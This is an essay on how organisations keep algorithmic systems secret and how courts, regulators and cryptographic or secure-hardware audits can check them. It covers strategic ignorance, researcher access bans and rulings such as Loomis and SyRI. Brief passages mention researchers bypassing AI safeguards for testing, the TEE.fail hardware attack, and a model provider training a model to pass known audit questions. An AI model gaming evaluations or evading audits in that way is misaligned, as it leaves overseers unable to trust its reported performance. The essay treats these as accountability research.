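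The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies strategic ignorance, which means avoiding or denying knowledge that would be harmful to have. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) she examines Ketek, an antibiotic that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2004 and that doctors later linked to liver failure. The manufacturer, Aventis, had submitted a safety study of about 24,000 patients. One of the doctors who enrolled the most patients had invented data and went to prison for fraud. Aventis said it had not known about the fraud when it submitted the study. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had inspected the doctor's clinic for a contractor, told Congress that she had reported her suspicions and that Aventis knew. McGoey argues that in such disputes each party tries to show that it knew the least, because knowledge brings responsibility.

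The incentive is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30% chance that its model illegally discriminates, and fixing the model would cost €1 million. If it never tests the model, a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering any discrimination and would impose a fine of €3 million. The expected cost of not knowing is

0.3 × 0.1 × €3 million = €90,000

If the lender tests the model and finds discrimination, it can no longer plead ignorance. Say the fine for a knowing breach is €12 million. Leaving the model alone would then cost an expected €1.2 million, so the lender would pay €1 million to fix it. Before the test, its expected cost is

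0.3 × €1 million = €300,000

plus the price of the test. The lender saves at least €210,000 by not looking, though its applicants may lose far more. Testing becomes worthwhile only if the regulator's chance of discovering the problem is above one in three. The heavier fine for knowing breaches, which seems perfectly fair, is what makes ignorance attractive here. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage, provided somebody enforced it.

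Strategic ignorance is hard to prove, because organisations also leave things unchecked for ordinary reasons such as cost or incompetence. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Some may have measured the overlap and not published it, while others may never have measured it. Proving that ignorance was strategic would require evidence, like Cisneros's testimony, that the organisation received a warning and chose not to follow it up.

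### Barriers to outside researchers

If a company won't explain its system, researchers can still try to measure the system's behavior from outside. But the company can make this difficult, because it controls the accounts and data tools that researchers use.

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at New York University launched the Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were shown each one. Facebook's own advertising library did not include that targeting information. The company told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut off their access to the library's data. Facebook said the extension endangered users' privacy and that it was acting in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official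 at the Commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

Facebook had also bought CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Some executives thought the lists were misleading because CrowdTangle counted likes, shares and comments but not how many people had seen a post. Meta closed the tool in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts, but only academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use it, which excludes most newsrooms.

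Users of AI products face similar restrictions. Companies' terms commonly forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards, although researchers may have to do so to test them. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account, and then two more that he opened to continue the tests.

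In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test AI models, in a paper that accompanied an open letter with more than 300 signatures. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts if they tested in good faith and followed rules for reporting faults. The promise about accounts matters because lawsuits are rare, but a company can close an account overnight. Companies reasonably worry that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers, so universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualified.

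The proposal has had only modest results. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought researchers' main problems came from companies' terms and account closures rather than from that law. The Index added a question in 2025 about companies' policies on legal action against good-faith evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software faults, published a standard promise that companies can adopt. Researchers' protection still depends on the company's consent, and only five of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of their models.

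### Which explanations fit best?

Technical complexity explains very little of what companies leave undisclosed in the Index, because most of the questions are about facts that a company knows or could easily look up. For example, a model's engineers know roughly how much data it was trained on.

The remaining explanations predict secrecy about different things. Fear of lawsuits should make companies most secretive about their training data, and they are. In 2025 they scored 15% for transparency about the properties of that data and 69% for transparency about their rules for users. Competition should make them secretive about computing power, where they scored 26%. Lawsuits and competition explain less well why companies scored only 25% on how people use their models and 29% on the models' impact. Part of the reason may be that developers that sell through other companies often don't see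 how their models are used. A company also gains little by publishing figures on its models' effects that critics could use against it.

Some patterns in the Index are probably just correlations. Companies that release their models' weights score higher on average than those that don't, but this is entirely due to IBM and AI21 Labs, which average about 81. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average about 30. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI models score 11 points more than those that didn't, but the code came out after the researchers had gathered most of their information, so it can hardly have caused the difference.

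The bargaining power of whoever wants the information explains more cases than anything else. It fits the higher scores of companies that sell to businesses, and it fits what happens in court. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* compares criminal trials with patent lawsuits, in which one company demands another's technical secrets. Judges in patent cases have generally limited secrecy claims, usually by ordering disclosure under strict confidentiality, yet criminal defendants, who may lose their liberty, often get nothing. Bargaining power does not explain everything, since a big customer may learn a lot that it never makes public. But it does predict that opacity will be worst where a system is used on people who neither chose nor paid for it, such as prisoners and welfare claimants. Weak enforcement makes their position worse, because an organisation that expects no penalty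 has little reason to answer them.

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, anticipated much of this in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, search engines and finance. He described a one-way mirror, through which companies learn more and more about people who know almost nothing about the companies. He defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that people could do something about it. He also distinguished between physical and technical barriers to information, legal duties to keep it secret, and obfuscation, such as answering a simple request with millions of pages.

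Secrecy is sometimes a legal duty, as it was for American police forces that bought the Stingray from the Harris Corporation. The device imitates a mobile phone mast to collect data from nearby phones. Police departments signed agreements to hide how it worked, and even that it existed, from defendants and courts. Daniel Rigmaiden, who was representing himself from prison on fraud charges, uncovered the device after he noticed the word "Stingray" in a handwritten note among 14,000 pages of court papers.

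Pasquale was right that contracts, property law and money sustain opacity at least as much as mathematics does. His account fits PredPol and COMPAS well, because their makers understood their formulas and chose to withhold them. It fits large language models less well, because a company could publish everything it knows about one and still be unable to explain many of its answers. He also puts more weight on companies that hide what they know than on agencies that never learn how their systems work. Most of the agencies that failed to give Brauneis and Goodman what they asked for had little information to withhold.

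## When is secrecy justified, and can a secret system still be checked?

Some organisations have good reasons to withhold information. A tax authority that published the signs it uses to spot evasion would help evaders, and a company that had to publish an expensive model would lose much of its investment. But organisations often use these reasons to withhold nearly everything from everyone, when they only justify keeping particular facts from particular people.

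### Four reasons for secrecy

Public bodies often justify secrecy by saying that people would game a known rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the US Internal Revenue Service, which may choose tax returns to audit by looking for features common among past evaders. If evaders knew those features, they would avoid them, and the features would stop predicting evasion. This argument is weaker when people can't easily change what the rule measures. A tax cheat can easily report an expense differently, but few of the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could have changed nationality to get a lower risk score, so the risk of gaming was no reason to hide that input. Sometimes gaming is even welcome. FICO, whose credit scores most big American lenders use, tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of a score, and borrowers who respond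 by paying their bills on time are safer borrowers.

Privacy is a good reason to hide the entries in the US diversity visa lottery, which offers about 50,000 residence permits a year. Kroll and colleagues explain that many applicants don't want anyone to know they applied, and that winners can face reprisals from people who assume they helped American agencies. Facebook also cited privacy when it shut out the Ad Observatory, but that justification was weak. The project's volunteers had chosen to share the advertisements they saw, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

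Companies also fear that attackers or rivals will copy a model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online and Meta could not get them back. The risk of copying is a strong reason to guard the weights of a model that could help criminals, but a weaker reason to hide methods. Cryptographers publish their encryption methods so that others can look for flaws, and keep only the keys secret. The chipmaker NXP instead hid the cipher used in a travel card in London and the Netherlands. Researchers worked it out from the chip and showed in 2008 that it was weak. Secrecy had kept the transport companies from learning about the weakness, but could not stop anyone willing to take a chip apart from finding it.

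The last reason for secrecy is to protect investment. A lender may spend years on a credit formula that a rival could copy in a day. Patents also protect investment, but they expire after about 20 years and require the holder to publish the invention, whereas a trade secret can last forever. This reason does not apply where there is no commercial investment to protect, as with FST, the DNA program that New York City's own staff wrote. It also does not justify refusing a confidential inspection. Drug companies routinely show regulators how they make their products without telling their competitors.

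### Do people ask too much of AI?

Some philosophers think that critics of opaque AI are wrong to ask for explanations. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that reliability can matter more than explanation, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Plausible explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes London's view as a consistency argument that machine-learning models should face the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

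The best reply is that a model can pass a test that doesn't resemble its real use. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them learned that asthma lowered the risk, which was true in the hospital records because doctors treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. Such a model could predict past deaths well, but if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could die. The researchers noticed the pattern because that model consisted of readable rules. Their neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned.

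London could answer that a trial in which the model influenced treatment would have exposed the problem. It probably would have, though some patients might have died during it. But London's defence of models that nobody can explain doesn't extend to models that nobody is allowed to test. Drug trials are convincing partly because regulators can inspect the data. Without inspectors, the invented patients in the Ketek study might have gone unnoticed. The argument therefore doesn't support nH Predict, the tool for estimating rehabilitation stays, because no outsider has tested its accuracy.

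John Zerilli and colleagues worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people do overestimate this. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why they chose it, none mentioned its position.

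Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because what we can reasonably demand depends partly on what is possible. An auditor can rerun a model on a case with the defendant's sex changed in a fraction of a second, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that we should sometimes hold algorithms to a higher standard than people.

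Holding AI to the same standard as human experts would end some secrecy. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, points out that some American defendants could not challenge the COMPAS risk score the way they could have cross-examined a human witness. A human expert who refused to tell the court how they reached a conclusion would not be very persuasive.

The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object to transparency on different grounds in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), arguing that people can see inside a system without being able to hold it to account. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and an organisation can bury an important fact under thousands of trivial ones. Code is also only part of a system, along with staff, managers and rules. Amsterdam's welfare fraud model supports their argument, since the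 city was open about its plans and still overrode welfare recipients' representatives.

But power can also be useless without information. Subpostmasters accused of theft had every right to defend themselves in court, but they kept losing until experts could examine Horizon's error log. Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure is not enough, but an organisation cannot fairly use their argument to refuse disclosure.

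Walmsley suggests that if people can't understand how a system works, they should at least be able to contest its outputs. Google Translate used to turn a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor", and one about a nurse into "she is a nurse". It now offers more than one translation. Contesting outputs works well when everyone can see the fault, but someone refused a loan sees only their own case, which cannot reveal that the lender treats a whole group worse.

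### Keeping a secret from the public but not from auditors

Somebody therefore has to examine many decisions together, but it doesn't have to be the public. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, including US Treasury staff, published a study of IRS audits based on confidential records of about 148 million tax returns. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, and the agency later said its own early findings pointed the same way. Tax evaders could learn very little from the study about how to escape an audit.

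Statistics agencies have long experience with this kind of access. Researchers work in a secure room, on computers that cannot send data out, and staff check their results before release. An agency can also grade access, so that each person sees what they need. For a secret rule that selects benefit claims for investigation, the grades might be:

| Who | What they see | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
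| The public | The rule's purpose, its error rate and its results for each group | Cheats could exploit the exact rule |
| A claimant | Their own file, the outcome and how to appeal | Other people's files are private |
| An auditor | The rule, the code, the logs and any files they choose | They may not publish details that would help cheats |
| A court | Whatever the dispute requires, in closed session if necessary | The parties may have to keep it confidential |

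Paul de Laat weighs similar objections to openness in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* and concludes that for now full transparency is feasible only towards oversight bodies. But everyone else then has to trust the auditor, who may be underfunded, too friendly with the agency or forbidden to warn anyone. The auditor also depends on the organisation to deliver what it promised. Godinot and colleagues mention an academic partnership with Facebook in which the promised data was repeatedly delayed.

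### How to prove that a decision followed a secret rule

Cryptography can reduce the amount of trust a secret system requires. Kroll and colleagues show how an organisation can prove, without publishing its rule, that it chose the rule in advance and applied the same one to everyone. They call this property procedural regularity.

The method starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The organisation combines a file with a long random number, called the key, and puts both through a hash function:

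commitment = H(file, key)

A hash function can turn any file, combined with a secret key, into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, or find a different file and key that produce the same string. An organisation can therefore publish the string without revealing the file. If it later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they produce the published string.

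Suppose a benefits office has a secret rule for choosing claims to investigate. A claim gets 3 points for an earlier overpayment, 2 for a recent change in income and 1 for each missing document, and the office investigates claims with 4 points or more. If each of the three point values could be anything from 0 to 5 and the threshold anything from 1 to 10, there would be 6 × 6 × 6 × 10 = 2,160 possible rules. If the office hashed the rule without a key, a cheat could hash all of them in under a second and see which one matched. Including the secret key in the hash makes this infeasible, because the cheat would have to guess the key as well as the rule.

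The office then proceeds as follows:

1. In January, before it sees any claims, it publishes a commitment to the rule.
2. For each claim, it makes one commitment to the claimant's whole file and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the first commitment, applied to the file in the second, gives the outcome in the third.
4. It sends the claimant the file, the outcome, the keys to both and the proof. Free software from a charity could do the checking.
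5. If the claimant appeals, a court can order the office to reveal the rule and its key, and can compare them with January's commitment.

Anna recently changed jobs and forgot one document, so her claim scores 3 and the office should not investigate her. An official with a grudge wants to do so anyway. He cannot produce a valid proof that the rule selects her for investigation based on her real file. If he adds an overpayment to the file, Anna will see it. If he lowers the threshold to 3, the rule will no longer match January's commitment.

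Favouritism is harder to catch. If the official spares a friend who scored 5, the friend won't complain about a missing proof, so an overseer has to check that every claim has one. Claimants could also pool their files and outcomes and gradually work out a rule as simple as this. A zero-knowledge proof gives them no information beyond the outcomes, but it can't stop them from inferring the rule from those outcomes.

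It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing the numbers. In many modern systems, software turns the calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications and encodes them as a polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3x + 1. If any step is wrong, the result differs from the polynomial that a correct calculation would give. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks one of p possible points at random, then

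chance that a false calculation passes ≤ d / p

If d is a million and p is about 10⁷⁶, the chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Real systems add further steps to hide the numbers, and their security also depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Kroll and colleagues apply all this to the visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won, then cancelled the draw because of a programming error. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its software and the list of applicants in advance, then derive all its random choices from one recorded number that it doesn't control and that is partly chosen at a public ceremony. The precaution is sensible, since an employee of an American lottery association was convicted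 of rigging a draw by installing software on the machine that picked the numbers. Even under this scheme, it would be hard to prove that the department hadn't added fictitious applicants and kept their places for its friends.

An organisation can also lose its key or commit to gibberish. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the worst about the missing file. They also stress that designers have to build these methods in from the start, because a commitment made today can't be used to check last year's decisions.

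### What zero-knowledge audits cost

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, such proofs were too slow for most machine learning. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, made them work for small neural networks. In their system, ZkAudit, the provider commits to its data and model and proves that it trained the model on that data. An outsider can then ask an agreed question, and the provider answers with another proof. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular title cost $10.59. Comparing each of about 1,000 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456, because it had to train a recommender twice to see how a change in the inputs affected its recommendations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit of a large American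 company, but the models they audited were tiny.

For a typical credit model, these proofs now take very little computing time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested a small neural network on German credit records. Proving one decision took 0.74 seconds, about 100,000 times as long as making it, but a lender could prove 400 decisions in five minutes. The proof covers the model the lender committed to, but the lender might use a different one on its customers. To show that it used the committed model, the lender could attach a proof to every decision letter. For a million decisions a year, that would take one workstation about nine days.

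Language models are much harder. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Its own method takes milliseconds, but the provider has to reveal a small part of the model's weights and internal calculations. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by not proving the training. The provider commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, because a provider that knew the questions first could train the model to pass. The provider then proves how well the model scored.

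| System | What the provider proves | Parameters | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 48 to 328 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One credit decision | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds |
| zkLLM | One run of a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At the last of these speeds, a test with 400 texts would take one graphics chip about 15 hours. But Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of the main operations, using made-up numbers as inputs, and did not time a complete proof. The leading chatbots are also probably far larger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as still too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, and proposes secure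 hardware instead.

### Secure hardware and whom it requires people to trust

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip also signs a statement of exactly which software it loaded. An auditor can use such a chip to test a model without seeing the model or showing the provider the test questions. The provider sends in the encrypted model, the auditor sends in the encrypted questions, and only the score comes out.

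*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for a language model with 8 billion parameters. It had to run on ordinary processors, which made it very slow. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. The model also had to be compressed, and it scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An auditor would therefore have tested a slightly different model from the one in use.

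Newer chips remove most of these problems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's protected mode slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the lack of protection across several graphics chips working together as a central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between them. For large models, secure hardware is now much more practical than zero-knowledge proofs.

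People have to trust the manufacturer, because its signature is the only evidence that the sealed area is genuine. They also have to trust whoever has the machine. SecurityWeek reported on an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems. With such keys, an attacker can make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and in an audit the provider often owns the machine and has the strongest motive to cheat. It would be safer to run the audit on a computer that neither the provider nor the auditor controls.

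### What a valid proof leaves unproved

All these methods can establish that a particular calculation took place, but not that the data was true. Prison staff ticked the wrong box on Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS form, and a proof attached to his score would still have been valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that ZkAudit does not protect against someone who tampers with the training data before the provider commits to it.

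A proof can show that the gap between two groups is below some limit, but somebody has to choose the measure and the limit. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. For example, a proof could have confirmed that the Optum model, which underestimated the needs of Black patients, predicted spending accurately, but not that spending was a fair measure of need.

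Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. The Australian government could have sent everyone affected by Robodebt a valid proof that the software had followed its rule, because it did average their income as designed. Somebody with legal training had to read the rule to find out that this averaging was unlawful.

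## What do courts and regulators do when a system cannot be audited?

Lawyers could read Robodebt's rule, but in other cases the system's owner refuses to reveal its rule, and a judge has to review a decision without knowing how the computer contributed to it. Courts in the United States and Europe have dealt with this very differently.

### Three American rulings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His file contained a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check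 whether a secret formula was accurate.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The majority reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, and that he and the trial judge had seen the same report. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

Checking the answers is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how much each one counts, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he spotted the error on his COMPAS form. The Wisconsin judges similarly could not find out how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The judges still ruled that the use of sex was lawful because it made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote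 that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The company that makes COMPAS had offered to file a brief about it, but the majority refused.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. But a judge who reads these warnings still can't correct for a score's error without knowing how large it is. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

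A month earlier, a federal judge in Texas had taken a much stricter view. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the program secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) records that the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would get.

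The district admitted that scores could be wrong but would not promptly correct them. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers, so to correct one, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all the teachers, which might have changed other scores. Small errors mattered because teachers who scored −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different categories.

The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were treated unfairly because nobody had kept their urine samples for retesting. Smith decided that the teachers also had a right to check the evidence against them and allowed their claim to go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a secret program makes a fair procedure impossible, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving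 the trade secrets intact". The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. Under American constitutional law, a public employer may use a crude measure, but Smith's ruling suggests that it may not dismiss people using one they can't check.

The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that nobody could independently verify (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*).

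The third American case shows that a ruling alone may achieve little. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community rather than in institutions. When the state cut their budgets, it called its formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them. A court made the state publish the formula, which was simple. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made a few more adjustments.

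The formula was easy to read, but its main fault was in the data behind it. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the state started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733. Its staff estimated that the budgets were too low for 10% to 15% of people. The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing while the lawsuit continued. The state had also abolished a step in which staff reviewed the computer's figure, even though they had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed.

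People who appealed then encountered another secret, the copyrighted booklet that the state's assessors used to score abilities such as eating and dressing. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but hearing officers would not let people use the booklet as evidence because its publisher feared copying. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the unreliable formula and the ban on the booklet both violated the constitution. He told the state to repair the formula and test it regularly, and he suggested that people could see the pages they needed under a confidentiality order.

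Idaho promised a new system by 2020, but missed that deadline and another in 2022. It also chose a replacement assessment with a secret manual. In 2023, a judge ruled that hiding the manual from the people assessed "defies logic", and left the state several options. According to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), the options included giving independent assessors access to the manual so they could help people appeal, or finding a tool without such secrets. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a tool in September 2025, more than nine years after Winmill's ruling.

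### Two European rulings

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could combine 17 categories of data from different public bodies, give people points for each sign of risk, and report those whose totals passed a threshold. The government used it only in districts it considered problem areas, and nobody had to tell residents about reports on them. (This was not the risk model in the childcare benefits scandal.)

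Civil rights groups sued, arguing that SyRI searched through citizens' data with advanced machine learning. The government replied that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell who was right, because the government would not disclose the model or the signs of risk it used. The government said that disclosure would lead people to change their behaviour to avoid detection.

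The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system. But it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody could verify how SyRI worked. The court found a risk of discrimination, and found that nobody outside the government could tell whether the government had dealt with it, but it did not find that SyRI discriminated. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

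An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too poor. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the credit-rating company must explain which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the customer to challenge the result.

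Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most customers could not understand it. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the outcome. Suppose an operator requires 600 points and a customer has 570. Learning that a 2023 bill recorded as unpaid lowered the score by 40 points would help the customer, especially if they had in fact paid it.

A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Countries may not simply exempt trade secrets from this right. Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the ruling creates no general duty to disclose algorithms.

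### Why the courts disagreed

The judges in Texas and Idaho objected to secrecy much as the Dutch court did, so this is not simply a difference between America and Europe. The cases differed partly in how much the computer's output mattered. Houston used the scores to decide which teachers to remove, and Idaho's software calculated the budgets, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted that the score had not changed Loomis's sentence.

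The weakest part of the Loomis ruling was accepting the trial judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He had given the score as one of his reasons, and nobody could rerun the sentencing without it to check. If appeal courts always accept such assurances, defendants can hardly ever win. The EU's court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even if the lender formally makes the final choice.

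The courts also differed over who had to prove what. Secrecy hurt Loomis because he had to show that the judge had relied on something improper, whereas in the Dutch case it hurt the government, which had to justify intruding on people's privacy. If Wisconsin had been required to show that COMPAS was accurate, it would have struggled, because nobody had yet validated the scores on the state's own population.

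None of the five courts forced a private company to publish its formula. Most let the formula stay secret and considered what organisations could fairly do to people without disclosing it.

### Records that authorities can demand

Lawsuits usually begin only after a system has hurt somebody who can afford to sue. The EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that evidence exists before then. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, systems must automatically record events as they run, and providers must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Authorities will be able to demand the documentation, logs and training data. They can also ask for the source code if they need it to assess a system and other checks have failed.

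Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, so an employer could lawfully delete them before a rejected applicant complained. (Banks may have to keep theirs longer under other laws.)

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas affected. The Portuguese law firm VdA and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, give the dates for several other duties in the table.

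| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models must document them | August 2025 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| Nobody may offer or use AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Logs, documentation and other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
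| The same duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before these duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives an employer that wants to avoid the new rules a reason to buy early. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

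The amendment may make some audits easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### Access for researchers

Authorities have limited staff, so the EU also lets outside researchers study the largest online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator vets the applicants, and a platform that objects because of trade secrets or security must propose another way to supply the data.

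This makes it harder for a company to close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to the Ad Observatory. But platforms can still obstruct researchers. X's terms barred even researchers who qualified under the Act from collecting public posts automatically, and the company had replaced its free data service with one that could cost $42,000 a month. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using a misleading "verified" badge and keeping a poor library of advertisements. This was the Commission's first fine under the Act, and X has challenged the decision in court.

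The Commission had begun its investigation in December 2023, so researchers waited two years for a decision. In October 2025 it also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome. Article 40 does not cover employers, insurers or benefits offices, though people have just as much reason to want outside scrutiny of them.

### Making secrecy costly in court

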